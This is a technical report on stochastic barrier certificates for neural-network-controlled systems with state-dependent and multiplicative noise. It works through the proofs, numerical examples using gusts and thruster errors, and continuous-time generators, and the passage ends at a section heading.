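# State-dependent and multiplicative noise in stochastic barrier certificates for neural feedback loops

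## How noise can depend on the state, and what a safety certificate must prove

A stochastic barrier certificate is a function that proves a lower bound on the probability that a noisy system stays out of unsafe states. Barrier certificates began in control theory for systems without noise, modelled on the Lyapunov functions used to prove stability. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the stochastic version to Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative random process reaches a high value if it does not grow on average.

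This report concerns systems controlled by a neural network, which *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) calls neural feedback loops. Such a system consists of a plant, meaning the physical machine, and a network π that controls it. The plant's state x is a list of numbers such as position, speed and attitude. At each step, the network computes the control input u = π(x), and the plant moves to a next state x⁺ that depends on x, u and a random disturbance w.

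Real disturbances often change in size or direction with the state or the control input. A gust pushes a fast aircraft harder than a slow one, and a thruster makes a larger error on a long burn than on a short one. Such noise is called state-dependent. Many published methods instead treat w as additive noise, which is added to the next state and has the same distribution whatever the current state.

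### The barrier conditions

A safety problem specifies a safe set of states the system may visit, an unsafe set of states it must avoid, and an initial set, within the safe set, of states where it may start. It also fixes a number of steps, H. The certificate must bound the probability that the system remains safe through all H steps from the worst initial state. No formula gives this probability in general. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) points out that nonlinear dynamics make the distribution of the state intractable after a few steps, even when the noise is Gaussian.

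A barrier certificate replaces that distribution with four inequalities, each of which concerns one state at a time. A function B qualifies if there are numbers γ ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0 such that

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
- B(x) ≤ γ at every initial state,
- E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state.

The expression E[B(x⁺) | x] is the expected value of B after one step from x. The number γ therefore limits how high B starts, and β limits how much it can be expected to grow in one step. When all four conditions hold, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

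1 − (γ + βH),

because a non-negative quantity with a small expected value seldom reaches 1.

Let a one-dimensional plant be x⁺ = x + u + 0.05w, where w has mean 0 and variance 1, and let the network output u = −0.5x. States with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe, and the system starts in |x| ≤ 0.1. The function B(x) = x² meets the first two conditions with γ = 0.01. Its expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.0025, so its largest expected increase is 0.0025, at x = 0. This gives β = 0.0025, and the certificate guarantees safety over 20 steps with probability at least 1 − (0.01 + 20 × 0.0025) = 0.94.

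That figure is very conservative if w is Gaussian. The state then settles to a standard deviation of about 0.058, so the unsafe states are about 17 standard deviations away. The bound is loose partly because B = x² uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so the guarantee also covers every other distribution with the same mean and variance. It is also loose because it falls by β at every step, reaching zero after 396 steps. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) slows this decline with a stronger fourth condition, E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x)/α + β with α ≥ 1. The example satisfies it with α = 4. The paper's theorem then gives a safety probability of at least (1 − γ)(1 − β)^H, which is still about 0.36 after 400 steps.

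The horizon H is finite because additive Gaussian noise can move the state any distance in a single step and, as Cao and colleagues note, will eventually carry the system out of any bounded safe set with probability one.

The fourth condition is the hard one to check because it must hold at every safe state, not only at those an engineer has sampled. The danger is greatest when both the controller and the certificate are trained, since the condition may then appear to hold on the training data but fail elsewhere. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem by monitoring the system in operation for evidence of failure.

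The four conditions don't require additive noise, because they involve the noise only through the expected value E[B(x⁺) | x]. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) state the conditions for a general next state F(x,w) and assume additive Gaussian noise only for the system that their method then certifies. Santoyo and colleagues prove the bound for noise multiplied by a function of the state. The software is more limited than the theory. In *StochasticBarrier.jl*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) present a toolbox for discrete-time systems that accepts only additive Gaussian noise, with a fixed variance for each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. They know of only two other available tools for the task.

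### Forms of noise

The forms below are ordered roughly from most restrictive to most general. In most of them, a noise matrix G scales and rotates a standard random vector w before w enters the dynamics.

| Form | Next state x⁺ | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | f(x,u) + w | Floor vibration that shakes a robot equally in every posture |
| State-scaled | f(x,u) + G(x)w | Gusts on an aircraft, whose effect grows with airspeed |
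| Control-dependent | f(x,u) + G(x,u)w | A thruster whose error grows with the commanded burn |
| Multiplicative | f(x,u) + G(x,u)w, with G zero where the state or input that multiplies w is zero | Random variation in a motor's gain, which has no effect while the motor is off |
| General | F(x,u,w) | Sensor noise that passes through the network before it reaches the plant |

The forms overlap. Multiplicative noise is a special case of state-scaled or control-dependent noise, and every row is a special case of the last.

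Suppose the noise in the one-dimensional plant now grows with distance from the origin, with 0.05 + 0.5|x| replacing the constant 0.05. The expected increase of B = x² becomes 0.0025 + 0.05|x| − 0.5x². Its maximum moves from x = 0 to |x| = 0.05 and rises to 0.00375, so the 20-step guarantee falls from 0.94 to 0.915. The conditions and the formula for the bound don't change, but the engineer now has to find the worst combination of drift and noise over the whole safe set.

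Multiplicative noise can make the result much better or much worse. With x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5xw, the expected next value of x² is 0.5x², so β = 0 and the guarantee is 0.99 whatever the value of H. Doubling the noise, to x⁺ = 0.5x + xw, makes the expected value of x² grow by a quarter at every step, although the same loop without noise would halve its distance from the origin each time. *Sparse Structure Design for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2022) warns more generally that a classical optimal controller designed without regard to multiplicative noise may destabilise the system in the mean-square sense, meaning that the expected square of the state no longer settles down. The applications it lists include frequency control in power grids, teams of robots and the segmented mirrors of very large telescopes.

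In linear models, the noise usually enters through the coefficients. *Learning robust control for LQR systems with multiplicative noise via policy gradient* (2019) takes a plant with a dynamics matrix multiplying x and an input matrix multiplying u, and adds fixed matrices with random weights to each. These random terms can represent real variation in the plant or an engineer's uncertainty about the model. The equations are the same in both cases, but in the second, a computed probability is reliable only to the extent that the engineer's uncertainty can be described as fresh random noise at each step.

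### The running example: a gust and the square of airspeed

Aerodynamic force is proportional to the density of the air and to the square of the speed between the aircraft and the air. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the force, as NASA's *Momentum Effects* explains. Let V be the airspeed in calm air and let a head-on gust add w to it. The square becomes

(V + w)² = V² + 2Vw + w².

The first term is the value in calm air. The second is a random quantity multiplied by V. The third is also random but does not involve V. It raises the average because it is a square and so is never negative.

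Suppose w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The squared airspeed then has mean V² + σ² and variance 4V²σ² + 2σ⁴. The numbers below are for gusts with σ = 1 m/s, with squared speeds in m²/s².

| V (m/s) | Calm-air V² | Mean with gusts | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of V² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 101 | 20.05 | 20% |
| 30 | 900 | 901 | 60.02 | 6.7% |

The same gusts thus produce three times as much noise in the force at 30 m/s as at 10 m/s. An additive model uses one noise level for all speeds. If an engineer fits it at 10 m/s, it understates the variance at 30 m/s by a factor of nine, and the expected value of a quadratic barrier function depends on that variance.

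Wind engineers have long used this expansion. Kareem, Tognarelli and Gurley (1998), in *Modeling and analysis of quadratic term in the wind effects on structures*, write the wind force on a structure as a constant times (U + u − ẋ)², where U is the mean wind, u the gust and ẋ the structure's own velocity. Expanding the square multiplies the gust by 2(U − ẋ), so a swaying tower has state-dependent noise, although its velocity is usually small compared with the wind speed. For a floating platform with 3,376 m² exposed to a mean wind of 29.6 m/s and gusts of 3.39 m/s, they calculate a mean force of 1,798 kN. The standard deviation is 407 kN for the term linear in the gust and 33 kN for the squared term.

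Kareem and colleagues show that the squared term w² hardly affects the variance but matters far more for extremes, because it makes large forces more likely than a model with only the Gaussian term 2Vw predicts. For a 20-metre water tower in strong turbulence, they put the expected peak response at 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.1 under the Gaussian approximation. A safety certificate is a statement about rare large excursions, so its noise model should keep w².

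The squared term also makes the shape of the noise distribution depend on speed. With σ = 1 m/s, the skewness of the squared airspeed (a measure of how lopsided its distribution is) is about 0.30 at 10 m/s and 0.10 at 30 m/s. Rescaling one fixed distribution cannot reproduce both cases exactly. A noise matrix still can if it multiplies a random vector with two entries, w with coefficient 2V and w² − σ² with coefficient 1, and the mean shift σ² moves into f. However, that vector is no longer Gaussian.

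The state can change the direction of the noise as well as its size. Lift is the part of the aerodynamic force perpendicular to the airflow, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, so it turns with the aircraft. In level flight, a sudden increase in lift pushes the aircraft straight up. If the aircraft banks by an angle φ, the sideways component of that push is sin φ times its size, and the vertical component is cos φ times its size. At 30 degrees, the sideways component is half the push and has a quarter of its variance. The sideways and vertical disturbances are perfectly correlated because the same gust causes both. A constant noise covariance fitted in level flight would include no sideways disturbance from this source.

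Lift also depends on the wing's inclination to the airflow, as NASA's *Lift Equation* states. At airspeed V, a vertical gust w changes that inclination by roughly w/V. Where lift is proportional to the inclination, the change in force is proportional to V² · w/V = Vw, which again grows with airspeed.

### Actuators put the network inside the noise

In the gust example the network influences the noise indirectly, by steering the aircraft to faster or slower states. With an imperfect actuator the influence is immediate. Suppose that an actuator has a proportional error, so that a command u produces u(1 + εw). In a plant where the command simply adds to the state, the next state is

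x⁺ = x + π(x) + επ(x)w,

and the noise matrix is επ(x). The network's output now appears twice, once in the drift and once in the noise. With a 5% error, a command of 2 carries noise of size 0.1 and a command of 0.2 carries noise of size 0.01. Retraining the network changes the noise even if nobody touches the machine, and anyone who wants to bound the noise over a region of states must first bound the network there.

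Spacecraft thrusters supply a well-studied case in three dimensions. Shrivastava and Oguri (2026), in *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors*, model the error of a burn u with two parts. A magnitude error lengthens or shortens the burn, and a pointing error adds a random vector perpendicular to it. For a magnitude parameter ε_m and a pointing parameter ε_p, the covariance of the error in the executed burn works out as

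ε_m² uuᵀ + ε_p² (‖u‖² I − uuᵀ),

where ‖u‖ is the length of the burn and I the identity matrix. Put u = π(x), and both the size and the orientation of the noise follow the network's output. Shrivastava and Oguri observe that mission designers typically represent such errors as additive noise, and they call this an oversimplification, because the underlying error scales with the commanded burn.

In their own model, the error vanishes when the command is zero. The older Gates model, a standard description of thruster error, retains a fixed part. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) uses a form in which the variance of the magnitude error is σ₁² + σ₂²‖u‖², the variance of the pointing error is σ₃² + σ₄²‖u‖², and a rotation matrix aligns both with the thrust. The noise is therefore control-dependent without being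 multiplicative. The two models nearly agree for large burns but differ in kind for small ones, and a controller that holds a spacecraft near its target issues mostly small commands. The Gates covariance is also discontinuous at zero thrust unless σ₁ equals σ₃, because there is no thrust direction to align with.

Sensor noise reaches the plant through the network. Everett and colleagues let the network act on a noisy measurement. In the simplest case, the sensors measure the whole state and the control is u = π(x + v), where v is the sensor error. Even if v has the same distribution in every state, its effect on the plant varies with the state. Many networks use rectified linear activations, which make π piecewise linear. Within one linear piece, the error in the control is the slope of π multiplied by v. Sensor noise therefore has no effect where the network is flat, but a small error becomes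 a large one where the network is steep, for instance where it switches between two manoeuvres. If v is large enough to cross from one piece to another, no noise matrix acting on v can describe the result, and the model needs the general form F(x,u,w). Everett and colleagues assume known limits on v but do not specify its distribution, which is enough to bound the set of reachable states. The fourth barrier condition contains an expected value, so it also requires the distribution, or at least a bound on that expectation.

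### The model in continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, and much of the theory describes them with a stochastic differential equation,

dx = f dt + G dW.

Over a very short time dt, the state moves by f dt, as it would without noise, and also receives a random push G dW. Here W is a Wiener process, the mathematical model of Brownian motion, whose increments are independent and Gaussian with variance dt. The typical size of the push is therefore G times the square root of dt. Santoyo and colleagues call f the drift rate and G the diffusion term, and they let G vary with the state from the start. In a neural feedback loop, both f and G may contain π(x).

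The barrier conditions change little. The fourth uses the expected rate of change of B instead of the expected change in one step. An operator called the generator computes this rate from f and G. For a duration T, the bound is 1 − (γ + βT).

The standard example of multiplicative noise in this setting is geometric Brownian motion, dX = aX dt + σX dW, a common model of share prices in which the random movement is proportional to the current price. It is also a convenient test problem because one can add dimensions without changing the structure of the equation. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which develops neural certificates for stochastic differential equations, uses it to measure how its method scales with dimension, and reports a limit of five dimensions for training with guaranteed bounds.

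The running example must be adapted to fit this equation. Real gusts last for a while, but the increments of W are independent over even the shortest intervals, and the idealised noise they represent has no finite square. The term 2Vw can become a diffusion term proportional to V, but w² has no counterpart in the equation. An engineer must either add the mean of w² to f and lose its effect on the extremes, or make the gust speed part of the state, with its own equation, and keep the full squared airspeed.

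## Proofs in discrete time: what survives when the noise is not additive

In discrete time, the squared gust w² causes no difficulty, because the disturbance in one step may have any distribution for which B has a finite expected value. The bound 1 − (γ + βH) then follows from the four barrier conditions, whatever the form of the noise. Harold Kushner published results of this kind in the 1960s. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) reworks them into a complete proof, and the simpler version below follows the same plan.

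### The proof

The proof uses supermartingales, which are random processes whose expected next value, given the past, is never above the present value. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at M₀ has probability at most M₀ of ever reaching 1. This is because the process, if stopped when it first reaches 1, still has expected value at most M₀. Its value is at least 1 in every run that reached 1, so the probability of reaching 1 cannot exceed M₀.

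Write xₜ for the state after t steps.

1. Freeze the system at the first unsafe state it enters. Freezing doesn't change whether the system stayed safe for H steps.
2. Define Mₜ = B(xₜ) + β(H − t). The second term is an allowance for the growth still to come.
3. Check that Mₜ is a supermartingale. At a safe state, B grows by at most β on average while the allowance shrinks by β. At a frozen state, B stays the same and the allowance shrinks.
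4. Note that Mₜ is never negative up to step H, and that it starts at B(x₀) + βH, which is at most γ + βH.
5. At an unsafe state B is at least 1, so Mₜ is too. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most γ + βH.

The noise enters only in step 3, through E[B(x⁺) | x], so the bound does not require additive noise. Cosner and colleagues state their theorem for additive noise, but their proof uses the noise only through an assumed bound on the same kind of conditional expectation, so the same proof works for non-additive noise.

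*Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, 2024) proves the same bound without Ville's inequality. If the system is frozen when it first leaves the safe set, then it has left by step H exactly when it is outside the set at step H. It is therefore enough to apply the fourth condition H times and bound the expected value of B at step H. Xue's system is x⁺ = f(x,θ), with no restriction on how the disturbance θ enters.

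The proof requires the noise at each step to be independent of past noise, given the current state. A gust that lasts for several steps violates this unless the gust speed is part of the state. The proof also requires B to be non-negative wherever a single step can land, and at least 1 at any unsafe state there. With Gaussian noise that means everywhere, even if the engineer has modelled only a bounded region. Papers differ in how they treat a jump out of that region. Santoyo et al. and Mathiesen et al. freeze the system where it lands. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) holds it at its last state before the jump. The choice matters more when the noise grows towards the edge of the region. If x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.5xw with standard Gaussian w, a state at x = 1 has a 1.4% chance of landing beyond 2 in one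 step. With constant noise of standard deviation 0.1, the same jump would take 11 standard deviations.

### Evaluating the expectation

State-dependent noise does change the work of evaluating E[B(x⁺) | x]. Take a quadratic function B(x) = xᵀPx and a next state f(x) + G(x)w, where w has mean zero and identity covariance. Then

E[B(x⁺) | x] = f(x)ᵀP f(x) + trace(P G(x)G(x)ᵀ).

If G is constant, the last term is a number that only has to be computed once, but if G varies with the state, so does the term, and software has to bound it together with f over whole cells of states.

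For higher powers, the expectation contains products of the drift and the noise terms. In one dimension, with drift f and noise gw, where w is standard normal, the expected value of (f + gw)⁴ is f⁴ + 6f²g² + 3g⁴. Santoyo and colleagues use the Gaussian moments to write such expectations in closed form. The odd moments are zero, and the even moment of order n is 1·3·5···(n − 1) times the nth power of the standard deviation. If f and g are polynomials in x, the result is still a polynomial, although its degree may rise. However, every case study in their paper keeps the noise constant.

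The controllers that Cosner and colleagues build from their theorem do rely on additive noise. The controllers use a safety function's value at the expected next state in place of its expected value, and subtract a margin for the error. For a smooth concave function, the error is at most half the function's largest curvature times the trace of the noise covariance. Under additive noise, the margin is constant. Cosner and colleagues estimate it from 15 minutes of walking data for a simulated four-legged robot on a path one metre wide. If the noise depended on the robot's speed, the margin would have to vary with the state and the command, or cover the worst case.

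### One loop under different noise

As an example, the loop x⁺ = 0.9x + noise has safe set |x| ≤ 1, initial states |x| ≤ 0.2 and a horizon of H = 50 steps. The choice B(x) = x² gives γ = 0.04. In the table, w has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Noise | Expected next value of x² | Largest expected increase β | Guarantee over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1w | 0.81x² + 0.01 | 0.01, at x = 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.1xw | 0.82x² | 0 | 0.96, for every horizon |
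| 0.5xw | 1.06x² | 0.06, at the edge of the safe set | None from 1 − (γ + βH) |

Suppose an engineer measures the noise at |x| = 0.2, finds a standard deviation of 0.1, and fits the constant model in the first row. The measurement fits the last row equally well, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the last row is correct, the fourth barrier condition with β = 0.01 fails wherever 0.06x² exceeds 0.01, which is at every safe state with |x| above 0.41, so the proof of 0.46 is void. The correct value, β = 0.06, gives γ + βH = 3.04, which is above 1 and therefore useless as a bound on a probability. Constant noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the value at the edge of the safe set, would be a safe substitute for this B, but it has β = 0.25 and its guarantee disappears after three steps.

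This proof still works when a moderate amount of multiplicative noise is added to the constant noise. Suppose the next state is 0.9x + 0.1v + sxw, where v and w are independent. The expected next value of x² is (0.81 + s²)x² + 0.01. As long as s is at most 0.43, the coefficient of x² is at most 1, so the expected increase in x² is still largest at x = 0, where the multiplicative noise is zero. This keeps β at 0.01 and the guarantee at 0.46. The stronger condition of Santoyo and colleagues raises the guarantee to 0.58, which also holds for s up to 0.42. An additive model can thus give a correct guarantee for a system whose noise is not additive, but confirming this requires checking the condition with the real noise.

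### When B grows in proportion to itself

The linear formula treats noise of 0.5xw too harshly. It charges the increase of 0.06 at every step, although the system can suffer it only at the edge. A better proof uses the fact that the expected growth is proportional to B. Suppose that

E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ ρB(x) at every safe state, with ρ ≥ 1.

Define Mₜ = ρ^(H−t) B(xₜ). At a safe state, B grows by at most a factor ρ on average while the multiplier shrinks by the same factor, so Mₜ is a supermartingale. It is at least 1 at any unsafe state and starts no higher than γρ^H. Ville's inequality then gives

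probability of leaving the safe set within H steps ≤ γρ^H.

In the example, 0.04 × 1.06⁵⁰ is about 0.74, so the loop stays safe for 50 steps with probability at least 0.26. At 56 steps, the bound on the failure probability exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

This geometric bound belongs to the family that Kushner introduced and Santoyo and colleagues adapted to barrier functions. Their condition, E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x)/α + β, requires α ≥ 1 and so covers only factors up to 1. Xue extends it to α between 0 and 1, which is the case needed here, with 1/α = 1.06. When a constant β is present as well, Xue's theorem gives, in the present notation, a failure probability of at most

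γρ^H + β(ρ^H − 1)/(ρ − 1).

Adding constant noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the 0.5xw loop gives β = 0.01, and this bound passes 1 at the 30th step. A small constant disturbance has a large effect here because the multiplicative noise amplifies it at every later step.

### A void proof is not an unsafe system

We can infer little about the loop's behavior from the guarantee of 0.26. With Gaussian w, each step multiplies the state by the random factor 0.9 + 0.5w. The logarithm of the factor's absolute value averages about −0.31, so a typical trajectory shrinks by about a quarter per step and tends to zero almost surely. The mean of x² still grows because rare runs of large factors outweigh the many small ones.

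A function that gives less weight to those rare runs does far better. Take B(x) = |x|ᵖ for different powers p.

| Power p | γ | Average growth factor of B per step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.914 | 0.80, for every horizon |
| 1.7 | 0.065 | 0.997 | 0.93, for every horizon |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.06 | 0.26 at 50 steps |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 2.06 | None after 8 steps |

Every row has the same loop, noise and safe set. The additive proof of 0.46 was invalid, yet the true probability of safety is at least 0.93 at any horizon. However, software that searches over polynomials can at best approximate |x|^1.7.

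Oumer and colleagues give a similar example with additive noise. Their system is x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.05w, it starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9. The true safety probability is practically 1, because the system jumps over the unsafe interval in one step and landing in it would take a disturbance of at least nine standard deviations. The best polynomial of degree three certifies a probability of only 0.006, degree six gives 0.108 and degree ten gives 0.389.

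In principle, a perfect certificate always exists if B may change with time. Let Vₜ(x) be the probability of leaving the safe set during the remaining H − t steps, starting from x. At every safe state, its expected value one step later equals its present value, so it satisfies the supermartingale condition exactly, whatever the noise. Computing Vₜ is as hard as the original problem. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) relaxes the equation that such probabilities satisfy to derive conditions for unlimited horizons, which a certificate can meet whenever the system is safe enough. In continuous time, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves a comparable result if the noise acts in every direction at every state, a requirement that multiplicative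 noise violates where it vanishes.

To show that a system really is unsafe, one needs a lower bound on the probability of failure. Xue's 2024 paper supplies one. Let v be a function that never exceeds M on the states the system can reach, and suppose that its expected value rises by at least β > 0 from every safe state. Since v cannot rise for ever, the system must leave, and the probability that it does so within H steps is at least

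1 − (M − v(x₀)) / (β(H + 1)).

Suppose the loop is x⁺ = 0.9x ± 0.5, with each sign equally likely. With v = x², the expected increase is 0.25 − 0.19x², which is at least 0.06, and the state cannot pass 1.4, so M = 1.96. From x₀ = 0, the loop fails within 50 steps with probability at least 0.36, so no certificate can prove a safety probability above 0.64 over those steps.

Under Gaussian noise, a polynomial v is unbounded on the reachable states, so it cannot meet the requirement that v be bounded. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proposes conditions that permit unbounded polynomials, and also gives upper bounds on safety probabilities in discrete time. Simulation is a cruder check on a certified bound. For a two-step population model with constant noise, Santoyo and colleagues certify a failure probability of at most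 0.574, while their simulations give 0.118.

### Actuator noise limits the gain

Return to the plant with a proportional actuator error,

x⁺ = x + u(1 + sw),

where s is the standard deviation of that error, and let the controller be u = −kx with gain k. The state is multiplied by 1 − k − ksw, so the expected next value of x² is x² times

(1 − k)² + s²k².

Without noise, the best gain is 1, which brings the state to zero in one step, and any gain between 0 and 2 shrinks the state. With noise, the best gain is 1/(1 + s²) and the upper limit is 2/(1 + s²). For s = 0.5 these are 0.8 and 1.6, and the best gain multiplies the expected value of x² by 0.2 at each step. A gain of 1.8 multiplies x² by 0.64 without noise, but with noise it multiplies the expected value of x² by 1.45.

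The same calculation applies to a neural network at each state separately. With u = π(x), the expected increase of x² is

2xπ(x) + (1 + s²)π(x)².

This is zero or negative exactly when π(x) lies between 0 and −2x/(1 + s²). For s = 0.5, the network satisfies the fourth condition with β = 0 if its graph stays between the lines u = 0 and u = −1.6x over the whole safe set. The lines meet at x = 0, so the output there must be exactly zero, which is rare for a trained network. An output of 0.05 at x = 0 makes β at least 0.0031, which lowers the guarantee by at least 0.16 over 50 steps.

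If the plant is unstable without control, actuator noise can make it impossible to stabilise in mean square. Let x⁺ = ax + u(1 + sw), where a > 1 and w has zero mean and unit variance. The input that minimises the expected next value of x² is u = −ax/(1 + s²), and the minimum is a²s²/(1 + s²) times x². No network, however large or nonlinear, can do better, because the minimum is over all inputs at each state. For s = 0.5, the factor exceeds 1 when a exceeds about 2.24.

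In *The uncertainty threshold principle*, Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1976) showed with a scalar example that the infinite-horizon optimal control problem has no solution once the uncertainty in the plant's parameters passes a threshold. *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Arbitrary Additive and Multiplicative Noise* (2014) concludes from this that mean-square stability is impossible as the horizon tends to infinity if the variance of the multiplicative noise is above a certain level.

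That threshold applies only to the mean of x², however, and other powers of |x| have different thresholds. *Control Capacity* (2017) measures how fast an unstable plant can grow before control through a noisy actuator fails. It finds that this limit depends on which moment of the state must stay bounded, and that lower moments are easier to control. For example, let a = 2.5, s = 0.5 and w be Gaussian. The best gain in mean square is 2, which turns the loop into x⁺ = 0.5x − xw. The mean of x² then grows by a quarter at every step, and no controller can make it grow more slowly. But the mean of |x| is multiplied by 0.90 at every step, so with |x₀| ≤ 0.2, the function B(x) = |x| certifies safety with probability at least 0.80 at every horizon.

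Proportional sensor noise gives the same formulas as actuator noise if the controller is linear, because the input is −kx(1 + sw) in both cases. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) notes this for linear strategies and leaves the exact limit for general strategies open. For a neural network, π(x(1 + sw)) and π(x)(1 + sw) usually differ, so the formulas for actuator noise do not apply.

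### Power-law tails and high-degree certificates

Large powers of x fail in the 0.5xw loop because multiplicative noise generally makes the state take extreme values far more often than the Gaussian noise that drives it. The probability of n unusually large factors in a row falls exponentially with n, but such a run multiplies the state by an amount that grows exponentially with n. The probability that the state reaches a given size therefore falls only as a power of that size.

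Harry Kesten proved this in 1973 for the recursion x⁺ = Ax + b, where A and b are random and fresh at each step. *Large deviations for solutions to stochastic recurrence equations under Kesten's condition* (2013) gives the basic requirement in one dimension for a long-run distribution: the average of log A must be negative, so that typical trajectories contract, and b must not have extremely heavy tails. Some disturbance b is necessary, since without it the state simply tends to zero. The probability that the long-run state exceeds a large value z then falls like z^(−κ), where the exponent κ solves

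E|A|^κ = 1.

Under mild technical conditions, the result holds if A sometimes enlarges the state, even when the noise is non-Gaussian or bounded. The paper also reports that Charles Goldie extended the result to certain nonlinear recursions with a contraction property, so it applies to some neural feedback loops.

For A = 0.9 + 0.5w the exponent is about 1.7, so any constant disturbance makes the long-run variance infinite. For A = 0.9 + 0.1w the exponent is about 22. Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025) prove in *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations* that, when typical trajectories contract, the average time to leave a ball of radius R grows like R^κ, where κ is this exponent, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power. Doubling the radius of a large safe set therefore multiplies the average time to failure by about 3 in the noisier loop and by about 4 million in the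 quieter one. Under constant Gaussian noise, the average time grows roughly exponentially in the square of the radius.

Rhee and colleagues build their proof from powers of the state, as a barrier certificate might. Over enough steps, powers below κ shrink on average and those above it grow, which limits the degree of a useful certificate. Under constant noise, the factor that multiplies xᵖ in the expectation is 0.9ᵖ, which shrinks as p rises. Under noise of 0.1xw, the factor is E|0.9 + 0.1w|ᵖ, which falls to 0.58 near p = 10 and then rises again. The function x²⁰ still shrinks on average and bounds the failure probability by 10⁻¹⁴ for |x₀| ≤ 0.2, but x²² grows on average by about 1% at each step. The 10⁻¹⁴ bound also depends on the twentieth moment of the noise, which engineers seldom know.

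State-dependent noise is a bigger problem for exponential barrier functions. Mathiesen and colleagues list exponentials, along with low-degree polynomials, as the usual choices in earlier work, and they can work very well under constant Gaussian noise. For example, B(x) = exp(8(x² − 1)) raises the guarantee for the loop with constant noise from 0.46 to about 0.997. But with noise of 0.5xw, the expected next value of B is infinite at every state with |x| ≥ 0.5, because the exponential grows faster than the Gaussian density falls. The fourth condition therefore fails for every finite β.

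A simple repair is to cap B at 1, since the proof only needs B to reach 1 on unsafe states. Capping makes every expectation finite and removes the extreme tail's contribution. For B = x² in the 0.5xw loop, the cap cuts the largest expected increase from 0.06 to about 0.0124, and the ordinary linear formula then gives a guarantee of 0.34 over 50 steps instead of none. The capped function is no longer a polynomial, so methods that search over polynomials cannot use it directly, but a neural network with a bounded output can represent it.

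## Proofs in continuous time: the second-order term and the choice of stochastic calculus

In discrete time, large single jumps can make the expectation of an exponential barrier function infinite. The stochastic differential equation dx = f dt + G dW has continuous paths, so a proof needs only the first and second derivatives of B at the current state. However, it is easy to leave out part of the second-order term, and when the noise depends on the state, the equation's meaning depends on the choice of stochastic calculus.

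### The generator

Over a short time dt, the change in B is approximately

∇B·dx + ½ dxᵀ(∇²B)dx,

where ∇B is the vector of first derivatives and ∇²B the matrix of second derivatives. In ordinary calculus the second term is of order dt² and drops out. Here dx contains G dW, whose size is of order √dt, so its square is of order dt and has to stay. The components of dW are independent and have variance dt, so the expected value of (G dW)(G dW)ᵀ is GGᵀ dt. The term ∇B·G dW averages to zero. Dividing what remains by dt gives the generator,

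LB = ∇B·f + ½ tr(GGᵀ∇²B),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The expansion behind it is known as Itô's formula.

The first part of LB is the rate at which B would change without noise, and the second is the average effect of the noise. In a valley of B, a random push in any direction leads uphill, so noise raises B on average, and on a ridge it lowers B. The matrix GGᵀ is the covariance of the noise per unit of time, and the trace weights the curvature of B by this covariance. Strong noise therefore adds nothing in a direction in which B is linear, while weak noise can add a lot in a direction in which B curves sharply. As in discrete time, the term is the same at every state if the noise is additive and B is quadratic.

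The finite-time bound follows from Dynkin's formula, the starting point of *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan). The formula gives the expected value of B at time t as its initial value plus the expected integral of LB along the path. If LB ≤ β at every safe state, then B(xₜ) + β(T − t), frozen when the path leaves the safe set, is a supermartingale. The discrete-time argument then gives the bound 1 − (γ + βT).

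When G depends on the control input, the network appears in both parts of the generator. For the actuator with a proportional error, the loop is dx = u dt + su dW with u = π(x), and the generator of x² is

2xπ(x) + s²π(x)²,

which is zero or negative exactly when π(x) lies between 0 and −2x/s². In discrete time the coefficient of π(x)² was 1 + s². The extra 1 was the cost of overshooting within a step, which cannot happen here. For s = 0.5, the network's graph may therefore go as far as the line u = −8x, compared with u = −1.6x before.

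Published methods differ on whether the noise can depend on the control. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, let G depend on time, state and control. *Training with Hard Constraints* and Ghanbarpour and colleagues let the control enter only the drift. Ghanbarpour and colleagues search for a polynomial controller and a certificate together, and this restriction keeps each optimisation problem linear in the controller's unknown coefficients. If the control also scaled the noise, the squares of those coefficients would appear.

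### One noise source that drives several states

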